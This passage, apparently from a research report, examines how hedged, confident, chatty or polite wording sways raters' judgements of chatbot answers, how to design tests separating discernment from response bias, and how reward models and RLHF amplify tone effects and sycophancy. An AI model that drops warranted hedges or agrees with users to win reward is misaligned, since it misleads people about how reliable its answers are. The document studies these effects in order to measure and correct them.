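Confidence can also put people off. In an experiment described by Aalborg University, 24 people used a chatbot whose answers varied in confidence. They rated confident answers as more credible and more often made the chatbot their main source of information. But some became suspicious when it sounded too sure of itself, especially when it could not support its answers, and others found it more honest when it admitted uncertainty. If raters differ in the same way, an average may hide opposite reactions to the same booster. Twenty-four people are too few to estimate how common each reaction is.

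### Fluent and conversational chatbots

Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information with a curt one that gave correct answers. According to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated the two equally highly. Eloquence thus seems to have made up for the system's errors when users rated it. An eloquent answer is usually longer and friendlier than a curt one, and may appear more helpful, so the comparison does not show which of these qualities mattered. The equal ratings also do not mean that users believed the false statements as readily as the true ones.

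A larger experiment tested conversational style with false answers only. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Each participant chose one of several sample questions and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. Those who received the more conversational version were more likely to find the information credible, even for absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

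Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to conversation weakening a common prejudice that machines lack human intuition and judgement. A chatbot that talks like a person and responds to the user's exact question seems less like a machine. McVerry's article does not give the size of the effect. Nor can we tell from it whether the style harmed discernment, because a chatty tone might have made true answers more credible by the same amount. This distinction matters to a developer comparing two equally chatty models, but hardly to a person with cancer who reads that ginger works better than chemotherapy.

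A human-like manner can also make errors easier to forgive. In an online experiment, Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg (2025, *Can you imagine?*) found that people were more satisfied with a chatbot's service when it seemed more human, and that this reduced the damage done by made-up answers. A satisfied user may still have noticed the mistake, so this result is relevant to preference labels but not to truth labels.

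### A polite chatbot and its false answers

In one experiment, a chatbot's politeness made people less likely to accept its false answers, although politeness might be expected to work like friendliness. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave 196 students a difficult 30-question multiple-choice quiz. Of the students, 76 worked alone, 68 had help from a neutral-toned chatbot, and 52 had help from a polite one. The chatbot answered 21 questions correctly and 9 falsely, and each false answer matched one of the wrong options.

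Pak and colleagues report that students chose the neutral chatbot's correct answers at a rate of 0.64 and its false ones at a rate of 0.25. For the polite chatbot, the rates were 0.62 and 0.20. The paper describes these in places as shares of the correct and false answers respectively, but this does not fit the quiz results. Students who followed only 62% of the correct answers and 20% of the false ones could have scored at most about 67%, while the polite group averaged 69%. The results do fit if the rates are shares of all 30 questions. Dividing by the 21 correct and 9 false answers then gives:

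| Chatbot | Correct answers accepted | False answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 91% | 83% | 8 points |
| Polite | 89% | 67% | 22 points |

On this reading, politeness greatly improved discernment, because students rejected many more false answers and hardly any more correct ones. Pak and colleagues, however, call the improvement modest. Their sensitivity index, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose only from 0.79 to 0.80, but it appears to use the rates before this correction.

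It is less clear that politeness was the cause. The researchers asked a language model to add two polite phrases to each neutral answer and to make it less conversational, like an encyclopedia entry. The result was often stiff. One false answer credited an invented Italian immigrant with designing Hearst Castle, a mansion in California. Its polite version ended by saying that his role "warrants polite further inquiry", which is likely to make readers doubt the answer. The polite answers were also eight to ten words longer on average, and students who read them found the quiz more mentally demanding. The awkward sentences may have made them read more carefully.

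The stiffness also explains how this result can be compatible with Liao and Sundar's. Their chatbot was more conversational, while the polite one was more formal, so calling both "friendly" would be misleading. Students in the quiz also found out after each question whether they had been right, as raters seldom do, so they would have learned that the chatbot was often wrong.

### Truth judgements compared with trust and liking

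The evidence for an effect on judgements of truth is strongest for hedging. Crowdworkers found more factual errors in cautious answers, and users changed their beliefs less after hedged ones. This may partly be a reasonable response rather than a bias.

The evidence on boosters is mixed. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked errors in 2.2% of assertive answers and 4.3% of baseline ones, a difference of only about six answers in 300. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, boosters made answers slightly less persuasive than plain wording did. Hunsberger and colleagues found that "this is proven" worked better than "evidence suggests", but they were comparing a booster with a hedge, not with plain wording. For a developer, comparing a model that hedges with one that doesn't is therefore a bigger concern than an occasional "definitely".

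The evidence on conversational style comes from credibility ratings of false health answers. Such ratings are close to truth judgements, but a rater asked to look for errors might be harder to persuade. The Radboud comparison covers users' ratings of a system, and the findings on bad grammar and human-like manner are about preference and satisfaction. Complex language was somewhat associated with higher quality scores but not with the number of factual errors crowdworkers marked.

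Measuring trust is a poor substitute for measuring truth judgements. In the quiz experiment, students trusted the polite and neutral chatbots about equally (5.7 and 6.0 on a ten-point scale, not a significant difference), but they accepted far fewer false answers from the polite one.

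## Testing a set of labels for tone effects

The experiments above used particular raters, topics and instructions, so they cannot show how much tone affected any other set of labels. A developer who still has access to the raters can measure this by giving them the same claims in two tones and comparing their verdicts. To tell whether tone made the labels less accurate, the developer also has to know which claims are true. Anyone who has only the finished labels has to rely on weaker statistical evidence.

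### Building the test

The developer starts with answers like those the raters normally judge and has experts check each one against sources. The experts should see only a neutral version, so that tone cannot affect the answer key. The developer should drop doubtful cases at this stage. After the experiment in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, the researchers realised that one of their "false" headlines, about bats as the source of the virus, was more misleading or unverified than untrue.

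True and false answers should also be alike in everything except truth. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) point out in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 31 experiments on news headlines, that false headlines mostly come from fact-checking organisations and true ones from mainstream media, so the two may differ in more than truth. With short answers, the developer can avoid this by changing one detail of a true answer, such as the country Kilimanjaro is in, to make a false one.

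The next step is to write the paired rewrites. Each pair should include a plain version, because comparing hedged answers with confident ones cannot show which tone changed the verdicts. "I think" is a safer hedge than "may", because "may" can turn a false claim into a true one. Boosters such as "definitely" should appear only in false claims or in true claims with conclusive evidence.

A language model can produce rewrites cheaply, but it may change more than the instruction requires. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase single-sentence scientific findings. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. A rewrite meant only to sound friendlier could therefore also sound more confident.

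In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) offer a partial remedy by rewriting each text twice. They noticed that GPT-4o corrected typos whenever it rewrote a text, so comparing the original with the rewrite also measured the effect of the typos. They therefore had the model rewrite the rewrite back to the original style, and compared the two rewrites, both free of typos. In a test of tone, raters would see a confident rewrite and a plain rewrite of that rewrite, but not the original.

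To check the method, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much beginning with a vowel changed a reward model's score, an effect that should be about zero. The single rewrite gave a false effect that grew with the number of typos, while the double rewrite stayed near zero. The method assumes that rewriting makes the same unwanted changes in both directions. This may not hold for tone, since a model could drop a caveat when making an answer confident and invent a different one when making it plain again.

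People who take no other part in the test should therefore compare the versions. One group reads each pair, in random order and without knowing which version is which, and says whether either version could be true while the other is false. The developer revises or discards any pair for which the answer is yes. A second group says which version sounds more confident. Belem and colleagues used a five-point scale, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". Their 129 annotators agreed only weakly (0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the developer needs several opinions on each pair. For a cheap first screening, the developer can have language models score each sentence's confidence from 0 to 100 by its wording alone, a method used in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026).

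Each rater should see only one version of each answer. A rater who saw both might guess the purpose of the test, and repetition would make the claim seem truer the second time. The third experiment by Phillips and colleagues is a good model. They divided 64 headlines, an emotional and a plain version of each of 32 stories, into two blocks. Each block contained 8 true emotional, 8 true plain, 8 false emotional and 8 false plain headlines, and any story that was emotional in one block was plain in the other. Each participant saw one block, so differences between people or stories could not be mistaken for an effect of tone.

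Each tone has to appear on both true and false answers. In one condition of *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers added hedges to an AI's messages only where it was wrong, and people's acceptance of these messages fell from 59% to 34%. Because no correct message had a hedge, this condition could not show whether hedges also lower ratings of correct messages. In another condition, the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, and 13 of them were on correct messages. The average correctness rating of those messages was 59.3 with the hedge and 81.9 without it.

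### Separating discernment from response bias

In a hypothetical test, a developer takes 100 true and 100 false answers, each in a plain and a confident version, and collects one verdict on each version. Raters mark 80 of the true answers and 30 of the false answers as true when the wording is plain, compared with 88 and 45 when it is confident.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, gives separate measures of discernment and response bias. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* applies it to judgements of truth. Calling a true statement true is a hit, and calling a false one true is a false alarm. With *H* as the share of true answers that raters call true, and *F* as the share of false answers that they call true, the two measures are

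$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. The theory assumes that every answer gives the rater a weak or strong impression of truth, and that the rater says "true" when the impression exceeds a threshold. The sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions that true and false answers make, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between those two averages. It is negative when the threshold is below the midpoint, which means that raters say "true" more readily.

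For plain wording, *d′* = 0.84 − (−0.52), or about 1.37 before rounding, and *c* = −½(0.84 − 0.52) = −0.16.

| | Plain | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| True answers called true (*H*) | 80% | 88% |
| False answers called true (*F*) | 30% | 45% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.37 | 1.30 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.16 | −0.52 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 71.5% |

Confident wording has barely changed how well raters tell true answers from false ones, but it has made them much more willing to say "true". Their accuracy falls because they wrongly accept 15 more false answers and correctly accept only 8 more true ones. If 90% of the answers were true, confident wording would instead raise the same raters' accuracy from 79% to about 85%. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor test for a tone effect, because the change in accuracy depends on the mix of true and false answers.

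The gap between *H* and *F*, a simpler measure of discernment, falls from 50 points to 43. Most of this fall comes from the shift in the threshold. If *d′* had stayed at 1.37, the new threshold would have reduced the gap to about 45 points, because *H* was already high and had less room to rise than *F*.

If all 400 verdicts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in *c* would run from about −0.64 to −0.09, so the shift towards "true" is unlikely to be due to chance. The interval for the change in *d′* would run from −0.62 to 0.49. The best estimate is that discernment hardly changed, but the test is too small to rule out a substantial change.

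A test on false answers alone would have found only that "true" verdicts rose from 30% to 45%. That rise is compatible with worse, similar or better discernment, depending on what happened to the true answers:

| True answers called true in confident wording | *d′* (plain: 1.37) | *c* (plain: −0.16) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.97 | −0.36 |
| 88% | 1.30 | −0.52 |
| 95% | 1.77 | −0.76 |

Players of *Bad News*, an online game that teaches people to recognise misinformation, rated false headlines as less reliable after playing, which researchers took as evidence that the game worked. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a reanalysis that included the ratings of true headlines. In all but two of the datasets, the game had made players more sceptical in general but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

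One exception was a study of 1,002 people in India, in which discernment improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Every participant saw the same set of headlines before the game and the same second set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants, half of whom saw the sets in the opposite order, and found no significant change in discernment or response bias. A test of tone can go wrong in the same way if all the confident answers are about one group of claims and all the plain answers are about another.

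Seabrooke and colleagues also measured discernment when raters used a scale instead of answering "true" or "false". They treated each point on the scale in turn as the threshold for "true", calculated the hits and false alarms, and plotted one against the other. The area under the curve measures discernment, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. This method uses all of the ratings and does not require normally distributed impressions.

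The formulas for *d′* and *c* fail when a share is exactly 0 or 1. The usual correction, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains, adds one half to the count and one to the total, so 10 hits out of 10 become 10.5 out of 11. Scores for individual raters are very rough when each rater judges few answers. In *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements*, each person judged two false items, so their accuracy on false news could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

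The sign of a published criterion also needs checking, because some researchers count a detected falsehood as the hit, which reverses it. The cyber hygiene study reports a criterion of −0.23 as a tendency to call news false. With the definitions used here, the same tendency would give a positive number.

### The matching regression

A logistic regression can estimate the same effects while allowing for differences between raters and between answers:

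$$\log\frac{P(\text{“true”})}{1-P(\text{“true”})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 C + \beta_3\,(T \times C) + u_r + v_i$$

*T* is +½ for a true answer and −½ for a false one, while *C* is 1 for confident wording and 0 for plain. *u<sub>r</sub>* accounts for how readily rater *r* says "true", and *v<sub>i</sub>* for how believable answer *i* is regardless of tone. The coefficient β₂ measures the effect of tone on response bias, and the interaction β₃ measures its effect on discernment.

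Without the rater and answer terms, the invented figures give β₁ = 2.23, β₂ = 0.63 and β₃ = −0.04. Confident wording multiplies the odds of a "true" verdict by 1.83 for true answers and by 1.91 for false ones. Because these ratios are nearly equal, the interaction, β₃, is close to zero. If *T* were coded 0 for false answers and 1 for true ones, β₂ would be the effect of tone on false answers only.

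Odds ratios will usually be larger once the statistical model includes the answer terms. Tone can change few verdicts on claims that are obviously true or obviously false, so if the set includes such claims, the pooled figures understate its effect on doubtful ones. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), which tests language models on factual questions, therefore reports odds ratios both with and without these terms.

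Replacing the logistic function with the normal curve (a probit model) gives the signal detection measures directly, with β₂ as the fall in *c* and β₃ as the change in *d′*. Sultan and colleagues used such a model, with discernment varying from person to person, to analyse 256,337 verdicts by 11,561 people. A test of tone should also let the effect of tone vary between raters and between claims. Otherwise, the model will overstate the evidence for a general effect when tone has a large effect on only a few claims.

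Small datasets may not support so many terms. Phillips and colleagues planned a model with varying effects for both people and claims, but it produced a singular fit, which usually means the data cannot determine all the variances. They instead fitted a simpler regression with standard errors that allowed for repeated verdicts by the same person and on the same claim.

For preference labels, the developer can pair a true answer with a false one on the same question and vary the tone of each. If raters choose the true answer 80% of the time when both are worded plainly, but 65% of the time when only the false one is worded confidently, the confident tone has lowered their accuracy by 15 percentage points. Comparing two versions of one true answer would show which tone raters prefer, but not whether they would choose a false answer because of its tone.

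### Choosing the number of answers and raters

Adding raters does not make up for testing too few claims. Tone affects some claims much more than others, as Phillips and colleagues found for emotional headlines, so the average effect across a small selection can be misleading however precisely it is measured. According to *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, ordinary sample-size calculations give the wrong answer for such designs because they ignore the variation between items.

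For true-or-false verdicts, the standard error of the average tone effect is roughly

$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\rho^2}{R} + \frac{0.5}{kn}}$$

where *k* is the number of claims, *R* the number of raters and *n* the number of verdicts on each version. The effect of tone has a standard deviation of τ between claims and ρ between raters. The last term is the chance variation in single verdicts, at its highest possible value.

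Suppose confident wording raises "true" verdicts by 5 percentage points on average, τ and ρ are both 10 points, and the developer can collect 4,000 verdicts, 20 from each of 200 raters. If all the raters judge the same 20 claims, the standard error is 2.8 points and the chance of detecting the effect is about 42%. If the developer instead spreads the 4,000 verdicts over 200 claims, giving each rater a different 20, the standard error falls to 1.9 points and the chance rises to about 76%. With only 20 claims, even an unlimited number of raters could not raise the chance of detection much above 60%.

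Raters don't need to see every claim. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* (2022) finds that experiments can keep adequate statistical power when each participant sees only some of the items. Having many raters also helps. If 50 people each gave 80 verdicts on the 200 claims, the standard error would be 2.2 points.

Changes in discernment are harder to detect. A change in discernment is the difference between the effect on true answers and the effect on false ones. Each effect is estimated from half the claims, so the standard error of the difference is about twice as large. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about four times as many claims and verdicts. A pilot test can provide rough values of τ and ρ.

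The usual advice is to use dozens or hundreds of items. Simonsohn (2025) argues in *Stimulus Plots* that five to ten well-chosen items are often enough, because a psychology experiment aims to make sure that an effect occurs for the supposed reason. But a developer who wants to know how much tone distorts a whole dataset needs enough claims to represent it.

Simonsohn also recommends plotting the effect for each item and not just reporting the average, and this is useful in either case. One experiment tested whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret if it concerns something that person did intentionally. On average they did, but nearly half of the 20 stories showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. If he did it on purpose, participants may have wanted to reveal the secret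 to get him help, which is a different reason from the one being tested.

### Existing labels without rewrites

If the raters are no longer available, the simplest check is to count hedges and boosters per 100 words and compare answers labelled true with answers labelled false. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) used such counts to compare advice from people and AI, and found that people used hedging terms about 40% more often. The counts are quick to produce but cannot show that tone influenced a label.

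Suppose a chatbot hedges when it is unsure, and 50% of its hedged answers are false but only 10% of its plain ones are. Raters who never made a mistake would label answers false at those same rates, which would look like a strong bias against hedging even though tone had no effect. If experts have checked some of the answers, the developer can compare the labels on hedged and plain answers that are equally true. This removes much of the problem, but hedged claims may still be more obscure.

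A regression on style features goes further by comparing answers that differ in one feature and are similar in others. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) applied one to 137,000 votes from a French government website where users choose between answers from two anonymous chatbots. They added the differences in formatting, length and language between the two answers to a Bradley–Terry model. When bold type was the only style feature in the model, an answer that used one standard deviation more of it had 27% higher odds of winning. The figure was 19% with four other formatting features in the model, and 11% with length and language added as well.

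Perhaps none of these figures is the effect of bold type. Better models may both use more bold type and give better answers, and no list of controls covers everything that makes an answer good. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that varies presentation and keeps the content fixed can settle the matter. They also ranked the models again after adjusting for formatting. The new ranking matched independent tests of ability slightly less well than the old one on all seven tests, though these differences could be due to chance.

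Controls can also remove part of what the developer wants to measure. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) points out that controlling for length or topic changes the question and can remove real differences in quality along with the unwanted ones. Hedges add words, so a plain answer of the same length as a hedged one often says more. Controlling for topic is safer, because wording rarely changes an answer's topic.

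The error can be large. When Reber and colleagues compared the scores that reward models gave to long and short answers, length seemed to have a much greater effect than it did in their rewriting experiment. But regression is sometimes accurate. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that a regression on language models' choices between numbers closely predicted the results of an experiment that varied one feature at a time (a correlation of 0.94). Numbers have few features, and the researchers could measure most of them, which is not true of a paragraph of medical advice. For truth labels, regression is more useful for deciding which tones to test than for replacing the tests.

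### Signs that the results are unreliable

If some rewrites altered the claim, the tone effect will probably be concentrated in a few pairs. Plotting the effect for each claim will show which ones, and the raters' written reasons may mention something that appears in only one version. The developer should have people who have not seen the verdicts recheck those pairs, along with some that don't look suspicious. Discarding pairs just because their effect is large would bias the result.

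Mistakes in the expert labels make raters look less discerning than they are. If one in ten expert labels in the invented example were wrong, *d′* would appear to be about 1.06 in plain wording and 1.00 in confident wording, instead of 1.37 and 1.30. The shift in the criterion would hardly change. If nearly all raters contradict the experts on a claim in both tones, the label may be wrong, although the raters may share a misconception.

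A second opinion on disputed claims is more trustworthy if the person giving it does not know which claims are disputed. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how language models respond to misinformation, a third person graded ten disputed items mixed with ten on which two people had already agreed, with nothing to tell them apart. The undisputed items show whether the new grader applies the same standard as the first two.

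Raters who guess the purpose of the test may start to distrust confident answers regardless of their content. The developer can ask raters afterwards what they thought the test was about, and check whether the effect of tone changes between their first few ratings and their last few. The developer can also show some raters only one tone. Phillips and colleagues found much the same effect whether participants saw one tone or both, so noticing the contrast between tones is unlikely to explain the effect.

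A test can make raters suspicious even if they never think about tone. Sultan and colleagues suggest that people's readiness to say "true" may depend on how many of the items are false and on whether they know the study is about misinformation. The criterion measured in a separate test may therefore not apply to the raters' usual labels. Mixing the test answers into ordinary work reduces this problem.

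High agreement among raters does not protect against any of these problems. If nine out of ten raters believe each of a set of confident false answers, two randomly chosen raters will agree 82% of the time, even though 90% of the labels are wrong. Correcting agreement statistics for chance does not solve this, because they still compare raters' labels with one another and not with the facts.

Some of these statistics can be high even when raters are guessing. Hosking and colleagues used one called Gwet's AC1. If raters ignored the answers and marked 5% as false at random, they would agree 90.5% of the time, and AC1 would be about 0.90. Cohen's kappa, another common statistic, would be zero. Hosking and colleagues describe their raters' AC1 for factual errors as good, yet in their next experiment crowdworkers marked far fewer errors than the researchers did. To see whether agreement reflects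 accuracy, the developer has to compare the labels with the answer key, separately for true and false answers and for each tone.

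## What models learn from labels affected by tone

When tone affects raters' labels, a comparison based on those labels can rank the wrong model first. If a developer also trains a chatbot on the labels, the tone effect can change the chatbot's answers, because the reward model will use any wording that helps predict raters' choices.

### Truth and tone in one score

Suppose the reward for an answer is 1.0 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false, with 0.6 added for confident wording and 0.6 subtracted for hedged wording.

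| Answer | Truth | Tone | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, confident | 1.0 | +0.6 | 1.6 |
| False, confident | 0 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| True, hedged | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| False, hedged | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Between two answers in the same tone, the true one leads by 1.0, which in the Bradley–Terry formula means that raters choose it 73% of the time. But the false confident answer leads the true hedged one by 0.2, so raters choose the false one slightly more often than not:

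$$P(\text{false, confident} \succ \text{true, hedged}) = \sigma(0.6 - 0.4) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.2}} \approx 0.55$$

If tone adds or subtracts *w* instead of 0.6, the false confident answer scores *w* and the true hedged one scores 1 − *w*. The false answer scores higher once *w* exceeds 0.5, where the gap between the two tones (2*w*) equals the 1 point an answer gains by being true. At *w* = 0.4, the true answer wins 55% of the time. A developer who tested this reward model only on pairs in the same tone would see the true answer score higher every time and miss the effect of tone.

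The tone weight needed to put a false answer first is lower for claims that are hard to check. Truth can add to the reward only if raters notice it and the reward model can detect it in new answers, whereas a hedge is visible in the text whatever the topic. If truth adds only 0.3 on an obscure topic, a tone weight above 0.15 is enough.

Random mistakes by raters only shrink the gaps between rewards and leave the order unchanged.

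### How training enlarges a small preference

A chatbot trained on these rewards will not simply copy how often raters chose each tone. With the usual form of the penalty for drifting from the original chatbot, the best possible result of RLHF is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π₀ is the probability that the chatbot gave answer *y* to prompt *x* before this stage, π is the probability afterwards, and β is the strength of the penalty. Training therefore multiplies the odds of one answer over another by *e*^(Δ/β), where Δ is the first answer's reward minus the second's.

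Suppose raters choose a confident version of an answer over a hedged one 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2, and the chatbot initially writes each version half the time.

| Penalty strength β | Odds multiplied by | Confident answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 98% |

At β = 1, the chatbot chooses the confident version as often as the raters do. With a weaker penalty it chooses that version more often than they do, because even a small lead in reward makes the confident version the better choice every time. Real training stops short of this ideal result, so the table shows only the direction of the change.

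Training also enlarges the preference for truth. At β = 0.1, a lead of 1.0 for the true answer multiplies its odds by about 22,000, so a chatbot that has learned the answer will almost always give it. When it hasn't, it can still increase its reward by leaving out the hedge. In the first example, if its best guess has a 60% chance of being true, the average reward is 1.2 for the confident version and 0 for the hedged one. If the chance is 10%, the averages are 0.7 and −0.5. The gap is 1.2 in both cases, so this reward always favours the confident version, however doubtful the guess.

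### Hedges and boosters in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined raters' preferences about hedges and boosters in four datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Boosters were also slightly rarer in chosen texts (2.72%) than in rejected ones (2.95%), so raters did not favour them. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. These results fit the experiments on individual answers, where hedges had a clearer effect than boosters.

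The difference is small. If each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, about 47% of the hedged texts were chosen, which corresponds to a reward gap of roughly 0.12. At β = 0.05, that gap would still raise the share of unhedged answers from 50% to 91%. The hedged texts may have been rejected for reasons other than hedging. One of the four datasets is named "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", which suggests that not all the choices came from people.

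Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched seven datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few recurring features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

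| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM (conversations about values and contested topics) | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 points |
| Reddit (users' votes on posts) | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | Says the answer depends on the person's circumstances | +1 point, not significant |

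Raters' response to confidence appears to depend on who they are and what they are reading about. Many developers mix datasets of rater preferences, and Movva and colleagues warn that opposite preferences may cancel out or have unexpected effects.

Hedging alone does not explain the 14-point loss in HH-RLHF, because raters may reject an answer such as "I'm not sure, what do you mean?" for being unhelpful rather than uncertain. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results show which tone raters preferred in conversation but not whether tone led them to choose falsehoods.

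### Agreement with the user

Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them, and a reward model can learn this preference in the same way as a preference for a certain tone. A chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy. It differs from tone because agreeing with a user often changes what the answer claims.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, assertive or empathetic. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of raters' choices in new pairs, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being chosen, and no single feature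 changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. GPT-4 judged which answers were truthful, so the regression cannot show how raters responded to errors that GPT-4 missed.

Agreeing with users is fine when they are right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the answer that agreed more with the user was preferred than the one that agreed less.

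| Type of comparison | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In the HH-RLHF dataset, much of the raters' apparent preference for agreement was a preference for answers that agreed with users who were right. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots, the preference for agreement was strongest on some claims that should have been corrected. The results for hedging also need to be checked against whether the answers were correct, because the hedged answers that raters reject may be wrong.

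### From labels to reward models

Changing fairly few labels can change what a reward model learns. Movva and colleagues noticed that Chatbot Arena voters often chose an unsafe answer over a refusal. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the clearest examples and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), while other scores hardly changed. The experiment concerned refusals rather than tone, but it shows cause and effect because the researchers changed the labels themselves, whereas the counts of hedges show only a correlation.

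Zhou and colleagues tested how the OpenAssistant reward model scores responses with different degrees of confidence. The questions asked for the capitals of various countries. Plain responses scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged responses means that the plain response would win 99.7% of comparisons, far more than the slight preference in the labels would suggest. However, the responses were apparently only openings such as "I think it's", with no capital named, so the scores may partly reflect how the model treats unfinished sentences.

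Fein and colleagues placed "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some complete answers to questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, keeping the facts the same. When they hedged only the correct answer, five reward models picked it 22.6 percentage points less often on average.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | After correction |
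|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 points | −3.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |

(A negative loss means that the hedge slightly helped the correct answer.)

The first model, the one Zhou and colleagues tested, lost the least accuracy, but it was little better than guessing on some of these tasks and so had little to lose. Skywork-Llama-8B led a standard ranking of reward models at the time, but on the mathematics questions it scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one 73.5% of the time. This is worse than the 55% in the invented example.

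The correction in the last column works inside the reward model. The model turns each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, **h**, and calculates the reward from that list. Fein and colleagues averaged the lists for hedged answers and for plain versions of the same answers, then subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction **p** that represents hedging. For every new answer, they removed the part of **h** that lies along that direction:

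$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

If each vector had only two numbers, **h** = (3, 2) and **p** = (1, 0) would give **h**′ = (0, 2). The first number, which represented the hedging, no longer affects the reward.

The correction removed nearly all of the penalty, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. It also worked on answers with other kinds of hedging. In 257 RewardBench 2 pairs, the correction changed which answer scored higher, and another language model rated the newly favoured answers as more uncertain than the others (3.29 against 2.40 on a ten-point scale). The same method failed to correct the models' bias towards agreeing with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right, and the correction could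 not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right.

Fein and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the corrected rewards, so how the correction would affect a chatbot's answers is unknown. They also did not trace the penalty to particular labels. Both people and AI helped select the training data for the three Skywork models, and the language models underlying Skywork may already have associated hedges with poor answers.

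### Whether a penalty on hedging tracks accuracy

Hedged answers may be rated lower because they are more often wrong. Zhou and colleagues gave nine language models from 2023 a set of 284 multiple-choice questions, with various instructions to explain their reasoning or state their confidence. Answers with wording that expressed certainty were correct 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers and 25% expected from guessing.

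To see how much of the preference this could explain, take a random boosted answer and a random hedged one with these accuracies. The boosted one alone is true in 36% of such pairs, the hedged one alone in 15%, and in the other 49% both are true or both are false. If truth is worth 1.0 and tone nothing, the boosted answer wins

$$0.36 \times 0.73 + 0.15 \times 0.27 + 0.49 \times 0.50 \approx 0.55$$

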